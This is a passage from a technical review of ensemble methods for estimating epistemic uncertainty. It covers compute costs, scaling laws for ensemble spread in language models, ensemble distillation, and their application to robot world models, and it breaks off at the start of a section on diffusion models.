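Developers can also train one network part of the way, then continue training several copies of it on the remaining data in different orders. If the members share a fraction $f$ of the training, five of them take $f + 5(1-f)$ times the compute of one. Branching halfway therefore takes three times the compute of one network, or 125 hours on 1,000 accelerators instead of 208 for the 10-billion-parameter model. Branching saves nothing after training, because each member is a complete network.

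The table compares the designs with five members each. It assumes that all matrices are 4,096 by 4,096 and that MIMO has 1,024 input numbers per token. The last two columns are in units of one ordinary network.

| Design | Parameters | Training compute | Compute per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads on one trunk | 10.02 billion | 1 | 1 |
| BatchEnsemble | 10.02 billion | 1.5 to 5 | 5 |
| MIMO | 10.03 billion | 1 | 1 |
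| LoRA adapters of rank 8 | 10.2 billion | 1, plus fine-tuning | 5 |
| Branching halfway | 50 billion | 3 | 5 |
| Deep ensemble | 50 billion | 5 | 5 |

BatchEnsemble's training compute depends on how much data each member sees. Wen and colleagues gave each member only part of every batch and trained for 50% longer than usual. Showing every example to every member would take about five times the compute.

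### Splitting the avoidable loss

Even a full deep ensemble misses the errors its members share. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, November 2026) works out how large these shared errors are and how they change with model size.

A language model predicts the next token from the preceding text. Its average log-loss has two parts:

$$L(q) = L_0 + \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}(p_x \,\|\, q_x)\big].$$

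Here $p_x$ is the true distribution of the next token after the text $x$, and $q_x$ is the model's prediction. The irreducible loss $L_0$ comes from randomness in the text, so even a perfect model has it. The second term is the avoidable loss.

Suppose $S$ members predict $q_1, \dots, q_S$. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues combine them by averaging the logarithms of their probabilities and rescaling the result:

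$$q_G(y) = \frac1Z \exp\Big(\frac1S \sum_{s=1}^S \ln q_s(y)\Big),$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking the negative logarithm of both sides gives

$$-\ln q_G(y) = \frac1S \sum_{s=1}^S \big(-\ln q_s(y)\big) + \ln Z.$$

The left side is the ensemble's loss on the outcome $y$, and the first term on the right is the members' average loss. Averaging over texts and outcomes, with $\bar L$ for the members' average loss, gives the spread:

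$$\rho = \bar L - L(q_G) = -\mathbb{E}_x[\ln Z_x].$$

$Z$ is 1 if the members agree completely and smaller otherwise, so the spread is never negative. It depends only on the members' predictions, and nobody has to know the outcome to calculate it. Subtracting $L_0$ from both losses then splits the avoidable loss of an average member:

$$\bar L - L_0 = \underbrace{\rho}_{\text{visible}} + \underbrace{L(q_G) - L_0}_{\text{hidden}}.$$

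The hidden part is the ensemble's own avoidable loss. The same algebra works for the mug. Suppose two members give a 0.9 and a 0.5 chance that it stays in the gripper. Then $Z = \sqrt{0.9 \times 0.5} + \sqrt{0.1 \times 0.5} = 0.894$, the spread is 0.11 nats, and the combined prediction is 0.75. How much is hidden depends on the true chance:

| True chance of holding | Average avoidable loss | Visible (spread) | Hidden |
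|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.78 | 0.11 | 0.67 |

The spread is the same in both rows, so an operator who sees only the predictions cannot tell which row applies. If both members had predicted 0.9 and the true chance were 0.2, the spread would be zero and the hidden loss would be 1.36.

Some of the hidden loss arises because no setting of the architecture's weights matches reality. Even a perfect posterior over those weights would miss this part, since the prior gives no probability to functions the architecture can't represent. The rest comes from gaps in the data and flaws in training that affect every ensemble member.

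Ravanbakhsh and colleagues treat all avoidable loss as epistemic uncertainty. This is exact if the model is fully calibrated, meaning that whenever it predicts a given distribution, the outcomes follow that distribution. The avoidable loss then equals the information about the next token that the text contains but the model has missed. To check calibration, they fitted corrections to the models' probabilities. These removed less than 1% of the estimated avoidable loss in their own models and less than 0.34% of the total loss in 45 public ones. The corrections may have missed some miscalibration, but there was no sign of a large error.

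### How the two parts change with model size

The study covers 72 ensembles of public language models with up to 671 billion parameters per member. Three families, Pythia, DataDecide and Delphi, include models that differ only in their random seeds. Other ensembles combine models with different training data or architectures, such as Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models of similar size. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also trained a family of models with up to 170 million parameters that predict text one character at a time. The main test used web pages from August 2026 to reduce the chance that the models had seen them in training.

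The following figures are for seed ensembles, in nats per byte of text. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues multiply the measured spread by $S/(S-1)$, where $S$ is the number of members, to make ensembles of different sizes comparable. This factor is 1.5 for the three-member DataDecide and Delphi ensembles.

| Family | Parameters per member | Average avoidable loss | Spread | Visible share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
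| Pythia | 14 million | 0.581 | 0.047 | 8.1% |
| Pythia | 405 million | 0.254 | 0.030 | 11.7% |
| DataDecide | 76 million | 0.354 | 0.034 | 9.5% |
| DataDecide | 1.3 billion | 0.176 | 0.021 | 11.8% |
| Delphi | 447 million | 0.331 | 0.031 | 9.3% |
| Delphi | 9.7 billion | 0.113 | 0.016 | 14.4% |

In the best case, the corrected spread was only about a seventh of the avoidable loss, and the uncorrected spread of the three members was about a tenth. Both shares are probably too high, because nobody knows the irreducible loss of web text and the table uses 0.334 in its place, the lowest loss any tested model achieved. If a perfect model could do better, the avoidable loss is larger than shown and the spread is a smaller share of it.

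Both parts shrink as models grow, approximately as a power of the number of parameters $N$. The spread falls as $N^{-\gamma}$ and the hidden loss as $N^{-\alpha}$:

| Family | Spread exponent $\gamma$ | Hidden-loss exponent $\alpha$ | Visible share extrapolated to 1 trillion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 0.20 | 0.29 | 19% |
| DataDecide, trained on C4 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 17% |
| DataDecide, trained on Dolma | 0.15 | 0.26 | 19% |
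| Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 pairs | 0.12 | 0.28 | 33% |
| Delphi | 0.20 | 0.33 | 20% |
| Character models | 0.08 | 0.17 | 13% |

With exponents of 0.08 to 0.20, a tenfold increase in model size reduces the spread by 17% to 37% and the hidden loss by 32% to 53%. As models grow, the spread therefore shrinks but makes up a larger share of their error.

The exponents for the spread do not depend on the irreducible loss, but whether the share grows with size does. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues repeated the fits for irreducible losses between 0.26 and 0.334, the range consistent with their data, and the share grew in every family. It would shrink in the public families only if the irreducible loss were below about 0.14 to 0.20. The extrapolated values are much less certain, ranging from 10% to 42% for irreducible losses between 0.26 and 0.334.

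After an initial phase, adding training data or context changed the spread little. The type of text mattered more. On chess games, chemical formulas, folk tunes and formal proofs, the spread was sometimes several times higher than on web text, though it still fell with model size. It fell more slowly with size on tokens that are hard to predict.

A small visible share can still be useful for ranking. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues estimated the avoidable loss at individual positions in the text, using a stronger model as a stand-in for the truth. For the largest models in each public family, the spread explained 27% to 54% of the variation in this loss, compared with 10% to 27% for the entropy of a single model. In the small character models, entropy explained more of the variation than the spread did at every size.

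Using the spread as a bound is harder. A developer could multiply it by the ratio of avoidable loss to spread, but this ratio fell from 10.7 to 6.9 between the smallest and largest Delphi models, so a factor measured on a small model would be wrong for a large one. The factor would also be an average over many texts, but the two-row mug example shows that inputs with the same spread can need different factors.

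### The cost of sharing a training history

For the branching experiments, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues trained character models for a total of $T = 200$ bytes of text per parameter. They saved copies after $b = 1$, 5, 25 and 125 bytes per parameter and continued training each copy on the remaining data in a different order. They then compared the spread between the original model and the copy with the spread between two fully separate models. The share of the spread that branching removes is approximately

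$$\text{share lost} \approx 0.857\left(\frac{b}{T}\right)^{0.445}.$$

Branching halfway through training loses about 63% of the spread, since $0.857 \times 0.5^{0.445} \approx 0.63$. The latest measured branching point is $b/T = 125/200 = 0.625$. The formula gives a lost share of $0.857 \times 0.811 \approx 0.70$ at that point, which leaves about 30% of the spread. On a second set of texts, the measured remaining spread at this point was between 25% and 38%, depending on model size.

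The exponent is close to one half, so the early part of training matters most. The first eighth of the run already accounts for about a third of the lost spread:

| Shared part of training | Compute for five members, in single runs | Spread kept |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 100% |
| One eighth | 4.5 | 66% |
| One half | 3 | 37% |
| Five eighths | 2.5 | 30% |

The formula is unreliable near the end of training. At $b = T$ the copies are identical, so their spread must be zero, but the formula gives only an 86% loss of spread. The experiment also had only one original model and one fully separate comparison model at each size, so it does not show how much the result varies between training runs.

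LoRA adapters preserve even less of the spread. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues froze the model at $b/T = 0.625$ and trained pairs of adapters on the remaining data. The adapters' spread was two to four times smaller than that of full copies branched at the same point. If full copies keep 30% of the spread between independent models, adapters keep roughly 8% to 15%. Even adapters with a rank of half the network's width had less than half the spread of full copies. Low rank may not be the only cause, because the adapters started with a fresh optimiser while the full copies kept theirs.

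For small differences, this spread is proportional to a variance, so a share of 8% to 15% corresponds to a standard deviation about 28% to 39% of that of independent models. An operator who used this smaller standard deviation in a calibrated-model condition would have to multiply the factor $\beta_t$ by about 2.6 to 3.5 to match an ensemble of independent models, which itself misses most of the error.

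Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tested whether rewarding the members for disagreeing could restore the lost spread. In copies branched at $b/T = 0.625$, the reward increased the spread by a factor of 2.3 to 2.7. But the members' own predictions got worse, which cancelled 93% to 106% of the added spread, so the ensemble's loss hardly changed. The extra disagreement mostly reflected errors that the reward had introduced.

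The formula might also help a developer who has branched one copy estimate how much spread a fully separate model would add, before training one. The developer would divide the copy's spread by the expected share. No one has tested this use on its own, and any error in a small expected share would greatly distort the estimate.

### Uncertainty collapse and larger single models

The falling spread in large models was already known. Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, calls it epistemic uncertainty collapse and explains it by analogy with an ensemble whose members are themselves ensembles. If each group averages $M$ independent networks, the variance between the groups is only $1/M$ of the variance between single networks. The total disagreement has not changed, but most of it now lies within the groups:

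$$\underbrace{I(y; \text{network})}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{I(y; \text{group})}_{\text{between groups}} + \underbrace{I(y; \text{network} \mid \text{group})}_{\text{within groups}}.$$

An operator who sees only each group's average prediction can't see how much the members within a group disagree. Kirsch divided 24 image classifiers into groups of increasing size and found that the mutual information between groups shrank as the groups got larger, as expected, even on unfamiliar images.

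Kirsch hypothesizes that a single wide network behaves like such a group because its layers average over many internal units. In ensembles of ten digit classifiers, widening the networks reduced the mutual information while accuracy stayed about the same. Kirsch then selected ten different parts of one wide classifier and treated them as ensemble members. They recovered most of the mutual information of ten separately trained networks. This fits the hypothesis but doesn't prove it, as Kirsch acknowledges. Similar experiments on large pretrained image models had mixed results.

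For a safety argument, it matters whether the spread falls because the model has learned more or because averaging hides gaps in what it has learned. Kirsch's digit classifiers became less uncertain without becoming more accurate, which suggests that averaging hid such gaps. In the language models, avoidable loss fell faster than the spread, so much of the decline accompanied real improvement. These results are compatible because wider networks had little room to improve on the digit task. Widening the digit classifiers also slightly improved their detection of unfamiliar images. The spread can therefore lose most of its size and still rank inputs well, but a threshold or bound set on a small model would fail on a larger one.

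Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) found in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* that disagreement between ensemble members did not meaningfully improve uncertainty estimates on unfamiliar data, and that a single larger network could match an ensemble's accuracy, uncertainty estimates and robustness. If so, a developer with enough compute for five networks should train one larger network instead.

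Ravanbakhsh and colleagues argue that this advice should eventually fail as models grow. An ensemble has a lower loss than the larger model when its spread exceeds the improvement from the extra size, and the spread shrinks more slowly than that improvement. In one comparison, two DataDecide models with 371 million parameters each had a lower combined loss than one model with 759 million trained on the same amount of data. The pair tied with a single model that used the same compute but balanced size and data better. But most of the ensembles they measured on ordinary text still did worse than the larger model. They predict that pairs of DataDecide models will start to beat a single model with matched compute somewhere between 20 billion and 750 billion parameters per member.

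At the sizes tested so far, Abe and colleagues are mostly right about prediction quality. Their conclusion applies less well to uses that need epistemic uncertainty on its own. A single larger network may give a better probability that the mug slips but still does not separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty.

### Two baselines for LoRA ensembles

The low spread of LoRA adapters seems to contradict *LoRA-Ensemble*, whose latest version Mühlematter and colleagues published in 2026. They trained 16 adapters on a pretrained image transformer and compared them with what they call an explicit ensemble. On images of skin lesions, the adapters disagreed with one another more than the explicit ensemble's members did. They also did better on the set of photographs with 100 classes:

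| Method | Accuracy | Calibration error, percentage points | Detection of other objects | Detection of house numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network, full fine-tuning | 76.6% | 14.5 | 75.6 | 76.4 |
| Single network with LoRA | 79.6% | 1.4 | 80.0 | 85.9 |
| Explicit ensemble of 16 | 79.8% | 10.0 | 79.0 | 74.8 |
| LoRA ensemble of 16 | 82.5% | 3.5 | 82.1 | 89.9 |

The last two columns show how well confidence separated familiar from unfamiliar images, where 50 is equivalent to guessing. The LoRA ensemble needed about one-fourteenth as many parameters as the explicit ensemble.

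The two studies differ mainly in their baselines. Every member of the explicit ensemble started from the same pretrained network, and fine-tuning changed all of each member's weights. Both ensembles in the table therefore share all of their pretraining. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues compared adapters with models that were trained separately from the first step. Both studies can be right, because adapters may differ from one another more than fully fine-tuned copies of one network do, but much less than independently pretrained networks would.

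The baseline does not explain everything, because Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also compared adapters with full copies from the same checkpoint and found less spread among the adapters. The training tasks may explain the rest. Their models kept training on the same kind of text, whereas the image networks had to learn new classes, which leaves adapters more room to find different solutions. A single network with LoRA was also better calibrated than the 16-member explicit ensemble and better at detecting unfamiliar images, so much of the LoRA ensemble's advantage came from gentler fine-tuning, not from disagreement among its members.

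Bayesian adapters have the same limitation, since they also vary only what fine-tuning adds. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues give the same warning about SWAG, which draws its samples from the last part of one training run.

### From language models to world models

All the exponents and shares measured by Ravanbakhsh and colleagues come from language models. The split itself is more general. If a world model predicts a continuous quantity and the loss is the squared error, then for a true mean $\mu^*$ and member predictions $\mu_s$ with average $\bar\mu$,

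$$\frac1S\sum_{s=1}^S (\mu_s - \mu^*)^2 = \frac1S\sum_{s=1}^S (\mu_s - \bar\mu)^2 + (\bar\mu - \mu^*)^2.$$

Suppose five world models predict that a mug will slip by 4, 5, 5, 5 and 6 mm, but its coating is slick and it slips by 9 mm on average. Measured against that 9 mm, the models' average squared error is 16.4 mm². Only 0.4 mm² of this is visible as disagreement between the models. The other 16 mm² is the squared error of their average prediction, which their disagreement does not show. The models' standard deviation is therefore 0.6 mm, although their average is off by 4 mm. The absolute error that RoboJEPA minimises does not split exactly in this way.

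Applying the numbers to world models requires further assumptions. One is that prediction errors for images, both the spread and the hidden part, fall with model size in a similar way. Another is that the branching formula holds above 170 million parameters, the size of the largest model in that experiment. The study did not test heads on a shared trunk, which some robot world models use, and its figures for adapters do not apply to them.

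When an ensemble of world models is built on a video generator, its members share all of the generator's pretraining. That may be nearly all of the training compute, so the members branch close to the end of training, where the formula fails. But unlike the copies in the branching experiments, which continue on the same kind of data, they then learn from unfamiliar robot data, so they may disagree more. As with Bayesian adapters, this helps only with what the model learns during fine-tuning.

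An operator could avoid shared pretraining, without paying to pretrain new models, by combining world models built on different public generators. The split of the avoidable loss holds for any set of members, and the Qwen pairs, which differ in more than their seeds, had the highest extrapolated visible share. But if one model is worse than the other, part of the spread comes from its mistakes, so the spread overstates the better model's uncertainty.

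The measurements also average over text that was not chosen for its effect on the models. A planner that penalises spread favours actions on which the members agree, including those where they are all wrong in the same way. The hidden share could therefore be larger on the planner's chosen actions than on ordinary test data, and the language-model experiments cannot show how much larger.

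## Distilling an ensemble into one network

Ensembles that share a trunk or a training history need less compute, but their members disagree less. Distillation starts from a full ensemble and saves compute only at prediction time. Developers train the ensemble, called the teacher, and then train a single network, the student, to reproduce the teacher's predictions on a set of inputs called the transfer set. The robot runs only the student. How much of the ensemble's epistemic uncertainty the student retains depends on what it copies and which inputs the transfer set contains.

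### Copying the mean

Suppose two ensembles of three members each predict the chance that a mug stays in the gripper:

| | Ensemble A | Ensemble B |
|---|---|---|
| Members' predictions | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.9, 0.8, 0.1 |
| Mean prediction | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Total entropy (nats) | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Mutual information (nats) | 0 | 0.29 |
| Prediction of an ordinary student | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Ordinary distillation trains the student's prediction $q$ to match the mean $\bar p$ of the $M$ members. Training it to match every member separately would give the same result, because

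$$\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^M \mathrm{KL}(p_m \,\|\, q) = \mathrm{KL}(\bar p \,\|\, q) + I,$$

where $I$ is the mutual information. Since $I$ does not contain $q$, it adds a constant to the loss and has no influence on the student. The two students are identical, and an operator with only the student of ensemble B can't tell that one member expected the mug to fall.

### Learning a distribution over the members' predictions

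Malinin, Mlodozeniec and Gales (2019), in *Ensemble Distribution Distillation*, train the student to output a distribution over the members' predictions instead of their mean. For outcomes in $K$ classes they use a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over lists of probabilities that add up to one. The student outputs one positive number $\alpha_c$ per class. With $\alpha_0 = \sum_c \alpha_c$, the mean prediction for class $c$ is $\alpha_c/\alpha_0$, and a larger $\alpha_0$ means that the members agree more closely. The loss for one input is the negative log-likelihood of the members' predictions $\pi^{(m)}$:

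$$\mathcal L = -\ln\Gamma(\alpha_0) + \sum_{c=1}^K \ln\Gamma(\alpha_c) - \frac1M\sum_{m=1}^M\sum_{c=1}^K(\alpha_c - 1)\ln \pi_c^{(m)},$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to non-integers. After training, one pass through the student gives both the prediction and the mutual information.

For ensemble A, the loss keeps falling as $\alpha_0$ grows, so the distribution shrinks towards the single point 0.6. For ensemble B, the best fit is about $\alpha = (0.91, 0.71)$. The fitted distribution has a mutual information of 0.22 nats, compared with 0.29 for the ensemble, and a mean of 0.56 instead of 0.6. The fit is inexact because this loss matches the average logarithms of the members' probabilities, not the probabilities themselves.

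A dynamics model usually predicts continuous quantities, for which a Dirichlet distribution is unsuitable. Lindqvist, Olmin and colleagues (2020), in *A general framework for ensemble distribution distillation*, let each member output a list of parameters $z_m$, such as a mean and a noise variance. The student outputs a distribution $v$ over such lists and minimises

$$-\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^M \ln v\big(z_m;\, g(x)\big)\Big],$$

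where $g(x)$ is the student's output. If three members predict that a mug slips by 4, 5 and 9 mm, each with 1 mm of noise, the student should learn an average slip of 6 mm, an epistemic standard deviation of 2.2 mm and an aleatoric one of 1 mm. A student that fits one Gaussian to the combined predictions would report a standard deviation of 2.4 mm, with no way to separate the parts.

These students describe each input on its own, so they cannot provide joint predictions. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Distillation of Uncertainty using Deep Latent Factor Model*, avoid this by modelling each member as a draw of one random function,

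$$f(x) = \mu(x) + \Phi(x)^\top Z,$$

where the student computes $\mu$ and $\Phi$, and $Z$ is Gaussian noise with the same value for all inputs. This is an epistemic neural network whose output is linear in its index and whose variation comes from trained members, not from a random prior network. It outperformed the other distillation methods in their experiments.

### Many classes and proxy targets

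The Dirichlet loss stops working when there are many classes. Ryabinin, Malinin and Gales (2021), in *Scaling Ensemble Distribution Distillation to Many Classes with Proxy Targets*, traced the failure to its gradients. Suppose there are 1,000 classes, and the teacher assigns a probability of 0.9999 to one class and divides the remaining 0.0001 equally among the other 999. The student starts with $\alpha_c = 1$ for every class. The gradient with respect to the student's raw score for class $c$ is

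$$\alpha_c\Big(\psi(\alpha_c) - \psi(\alpha_0) - \frac1M\sum_m \ln\pi_c^{(m)}\Big),$$

where $\psi$ is the derivative of $\ln\Gamma$. This gives about −7.5 for the likely class and +8.6 for each unlikely one. The unlikely classes together therefore pull more than 1,000 times as hard as the likely class, and the student spends its training on differences between tiny probabilities. In ordinary distillation the two sides balance, at about −1 and +1 in total.

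The remedy is to replace the individual predictions with a proxy, a Dirichlet distribution that has roughly the same mean and the same overall disagreement as the ensemble:

$$\beta_c = \bar\pi_c\,\beta_0 + 1, \qquad \beta_0 = \frac{K-1}{2\sum_c \bar\pi_c\big(\ln\bar\pi_c - \frac1M\sum_m\ln\pi_c^{(m)}\big)}.$$

The student then minimises the reverse KL divergence to this proxy, averaging over its own distribution instead of the proxy's. This lets the likely class keep its influence as the number of classes grows. Ryabinin and colleagues used the method with 1,000 image classes and with 40,000 word pieces in translation, where the original loss did not begin to converge.

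By design, the proxy discards the shape of the disagreement, including whether the members form separate groups. This is reasonable for ranking inputs, but a Bayesian oracle has to detect when a small group of members predicts a spill.

### One head per teacher

*Hydra* (Tran, Veeling and colleagues, 2020) keeps the ensemble members separate in the student, which has one shared trunk and one head per member. A single head first learns the ensemble's mean prediction. It is then copied once per member, and each copy is trained on that member's predictions. The heads therefore have different targets, unlike ordinary heads on a shared trunk. Because each head represents the same member for every input, the student can make joint predictions across inputs.

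Hydra saves less compute than a Dirichlet student, because heads large enough to differ take up much of the network. Tran and colleagues needed 14 times the parameters and nearly 7 times the prediction compute of one small image classifier to copy 50 of them. *Simple Regularisation for Uncertainty-Aware Knowledge Distillation* (2022) tries to avoid the two-phase training and adds a loss term that encourages the heads to differ.

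### What the early students kept

The tests from 2019 to 2021 are mainly of historical interest because their networks are small by today's standards, but they compare students directly with their own teachers. In the detection scores below, 50 means guessing and 100 is perfect. Scores for the single networks use total uncertainty, and the other scores use measures of disagreement.

| Student and test | Single network | Teacher | Student |
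|---|---|---|---|
| Dirichlet, photographs in 100 classes: error rate | 30.4% | 26.3% | 27.9% |
| Same: calibration error, percentage points | 9.3 | 1.2 | 4.9 |
| Same: detecting photographs of scenes | 75.6 | 88.4 | 83.8 |
| Proxy, ImageNet: accuracy | 75.9% | 79.0% | 77.1% |
| Same: detecting objects of unknown classes | 50.7 | 62.7 | 53.2 |
| Proxy, English-to-German translation: detecting French input | 27.1 | 73.6 | 60.1 |
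| Hydra, photographs in 10 classes: accuracy | not reported | 92.3% | 89.9% |
| Same: mutual information on familiar images | not applicable | 0.106 | 0.007 |

The students kept part of the gain in accuracy and a varying share of the gain in detection, but the size of the uncertainty changed much more. On familiar images, Hydra's heads underestimated the teacher's mutual information by a factor of 14, and a Dirichlet student in the same test underestimated it by a factor of 4. On unfamiliar images of house numbers, the average gap between student and teacher was 0.36 nats for Hydra and 0.39 nats for the Dirichlet student, about four times the gap on familiar images.

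For ImageNet, Ryabinin and colleagues also computed the proxy directly from the ensemble's predictions. It scored 62.9 at detecting unknown classes, matching the ensemble. The drop to 53.2 therefore arose because the student had failed to learn the Dirichlet distribution for unfamiliar objects, not because the ensemble was described with a Dirichlet distribution.

Lindqvist and colleagues compared ten-member regression ensembles with the students distilled from them on five small datasets. The students' errors were nearly as small as the ensembles' on some datasets, but their log-loss was worse on all five, and they were worse at ranking inputs by uncertainty on four.

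### Calibration and what comes from the teacher

A student can match its teacher's accuracy but be less well calibrated. In the test with 100 classes, the student's confidence was off by four times as much as the teacher's. *Foundations of Reliable Inference* (Huang, 2026) also shows a case in which distillation fails to transfer calibration from a large network to a small one. Its proposed remedy is to have the small network output a set of probability distributions that contains the large network's prediction with high probability. This is a credal set, as used in Guaranteed Safe AI, but the guarantee covers only agreement with the large network, whose prediction may itself be wrong.

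Some of the uncertainty a student seems to inherit may not come from its teacher. In a preregistered test, Abbasi (2026, *Unknown-Traffic Detection, Calibration and Shortcut Reliance in Distilled Encrypted-Traffic Classifiers*) distilled a five-member ensemble into a student 112 times smaller. The networks identify which web service an encrypted connection belongs to, and an operator wants them to notice unknown services. With scores based on the networks' outputs, distilled students detected unknown services no better than a student trained without a teacher.

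In a later exploratory analysis, Abbasi based the score on internal features. The teacher then outperformed the directly trained student, and one distilled student recovered most of that advantage. But a student trained without a teacher recovered even more of it when the training labels assigned a small probability to the wrong classes. Comparing distilled students only with their teacher would not show this. However, a teacher that relied on a misleading feature did pass its overconfidence to a student that had never seen the feature.

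### Small draft models for a large language model

Recent work applies distillation to language models. *Toward Efficient Uncertainty in LLMs through Evidential Knowledge Distillation* (2025) trains a Dirichlet student on one model's predictions for differently worded prompts. *Efficient Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation for Large Language Models via Knowledge Distillation* (Park, Yeom and colleagues, February 2026) instead uses draft models, which are small models that some systems already run to propose text for a large model to check.

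If $q_1, \dots, q_K$ are the drafts' predictions for the next token, $\bar q$ is their average and $p_T$ is the average prediction over plausible versions of the large model, the estimate is

$$\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^K \mathrm{KL}(q_k\,\|\,p_T) = \underbrace{\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^K \mathrm{KL}(q_k\,\|\,\bar q)}_{\text{disagreement among drafts}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{KL}(\bar q\,\|\,p_T)}_{\text{distance from the large model}}.$$

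Another distilled model replaces $p_T$. The study also derives an upper bound on the large model's epistemic uncertainty, but computing it requires many versions of the large model. The practical estimate assumes that the drafts can replace those versions, and it is no longer guaranteed to be an upper bound. The second term may also be large only because small models predict less well.

The experiments used a model with 8 billion parameters and six draft models with 3 billion each, on school mathematics problems. The drafts needed separate parts of the training data, because drafts that differed only in their starting weights converged on almost the same predictions.

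| Drafts | Root-mean-square error | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters, no distillation | 0.327 | 0.878 |
| 3 billion, distilled on separate data | 0.204 | 0.917 |
| 1 billion, no distillation | 0.572 | 0.819 |
| 1 billion, distilled on separate data | 0.444 | 0.895 |

Distillation mainly corrected the size of the estimates, since the ranking was already good. At detecting wrong answers, the distilled 3-billion-parameter drafts scored 0.784 and the undistilled ones 0.785.

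The "true" uncertainty in these comparisons is the disagreement among three copies of the same 8-billion-parameter model with random low-rank noise added to their weights. Like Bayesian adapters, the copies share all their pretraining. The rank correlation of 0.917 therefore shows that small models can predict where a large model is sensitive to noise, but not that they can reproduce the spread of separately trained 8-billion-parameter models.

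Any saving in compute is also modest. Six 3-billion-parameter drafts plus one pass of the large model take 8% more compute than three passes of the large model. With 1-billion-parameter drafts, the total is 42% lower than for those three passes.

### Predicting the variance without an ensemble

Zanger, Van der Vaart and colleagues (2025), in *Contextual Similarity Distillation*, estimate an ensemble's variance without training the ensemble. They rely on a theoretical result about extremely wide networks. Under certain conditions, the variance of infinitely many such networks at an input $x$ is

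$$\mathrm{Var}[f(x)] = \Theta(x,x) - \Theta(x,X)\,\Theta(X,X)^{-1}\,\Theta(X,x),$$

where $X$ is the set of training inputs and $\Theta$ is the neural tangent kernel. It measures how similar two inputs are by comparing how the network's output for each would change with the weights.

Suppose the training data contain one mug, and each mug has a similarity of 4 to itself. A new mug with a similarity of 3 to the training mug has a variance of $4 - 3^2/4 = 1.75$. A new mug with a similarity of 1 has a variance of 3.75.

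Inverting $\Theta(X,X)$ takes too much compute for a large dataset. But the subtracted term equals the prediction a wide network would make at $x$ after training on the inputs $X$ with their similarities to $x$ as labels. Zanger and colleagues therefore train one network $g(x_i, c)$ to predict the similarity between a training input $x_i$ and a context input $c$. For a new input $x$, the operator computes $\Theta(x,x) - g(x,x)$.

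On four sets of small greyscale images, the method separated familiar from unfamiliar inputs with an average score of 96.6, compared with 94.0 for 15 separate networks. Adding unlabelled images from the unfamiliar sets to the context inputs raised the score to 98.6. These scores measure how well the method detects unfamiliar inputs, not how closely it reproduces the ensemble's variance.

The derivation is exact only for infinitely wide networks and a test input known in advance. In practice, Zanger and colleagues also compute the similarity from the last-layer features of an untrained network. The formula does not use outcomes, so the estimate measures how novel an input is. It would be the same whether the familiar mugs always held or often slipped.

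Zanger (2026), in *Efficient Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, connects the same theory to random network distillation, an older method that trains a network to copy a fixed random network on the training inputs. The size of the copying error on a new input is the uncertainty estimate, and in the idealised limit of very wide networks it corresponds to ensemble variance. The method relies on the trained network failing to generalise beyond the training inputs, a failure that would be a hidden error in a Dirichlet student.

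### Disagreement outside the transfer set

A student learns how much the ensemble's members disagree only for inputs in the transfer set. Malinin and colleagues showed the effect of this on an artificial problem whose three classes form the arms of a spiral. Near the data, the student reproduced the uncertainty of a 100-network ensemble, but farther out its epistemic uncertainty was low in some regions where the ensemble's was high. Adding a ring of distant inputs, labeled with the ensemble's predictions, fixed the problem. Malinin and colleagues also note that members usually disagree less on their own training data than on new data, so a student distilled on that same training data learns too little disagreement even near familiar inputs.

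Lindqvist and colleagues' regression example avoids the problem by design. They trained the ensemble on inputs between −3 and 3, then trained the student on the ensemble's predictions for inputs between −5 and 5, the same range as the test.

*Knowledge Distillation of Uncertainty using Deep Latent Factor Model* states the limitation formally. If the means and covariances of the student and the ideal model change smoothly with the input, the student's error at $x$ is at most its error at the nearest transfer point $x_{(1)}$ plus $C\lVert x - x_{(1)}\rVert$ for some constant $C$. The bound grows with distance from the transfer points, and nobody knows $C$ for a large network.

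A robot developer can cover part of the gap, because the teacher can label any input without a real trial. The transfer set could combine recorded images with unusual movements, including movements a planner selected because the student rated them safe. An unfamiliar coating is harder to cover, because the developer needs images of it or something similar. If the developer has those images, it may be better to collect real outcomes too.

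Even a student that copied its ensemble perfectly would miss the errors that the ensemble's disagreement fails to reveal. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) tested five world models that differed only in their random seeds. The rank correlation between the models' disagreement and their prediction error was 0.678 when a policy for the task chose the actions, but only 0.027 when the actions were random. Combining disagreement with a measure of distance from the training data improved the overall ranking of errors, which suggests that a student would also need a separate check for unfamiliar inputs.

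### Compute and the missing world-model test

For the hypothetical world model with 10 billion parameters, training five teachers takes five training runs. If the teachers label all one trillion tokens and a student of the same size trains on them from scratch, the total rises to about 7.7 runs. If the student starts from one teacher's weights and uses a tenth of the tokens, the total is about 5.3. Each planning decision then takes 10 minutes on one accelerator with the student, compared with 48 minutes with the ensemble. Excluding the teachers' training, the computation saved in planning offsets the computation used for distillation after about 17,000 decisions if the student uses a tenth of the tokens, or 170,000 if it uses all of them.

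No one appears to have published work that distills an ensemble of world models, or of other learned dynamics models, into one network. The closest alternative is *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025), which fits several small predictors to one frozen world model and measures how much they disagree, avoiding the need to build such an ensemble.

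## Parameter uncertainty in diffusion models

Most of the methods described so far suit a network that predicts in a single pass. Video world models such as Cosmos 3 and Dianjing start from random noise and apply the same network dozens of times to produce one prediction. To measure such a model's epistemic uncertainty, an operator has to separate it from the variation caused by the noise and track it through all the steps.

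### Sampling from a diffusion model

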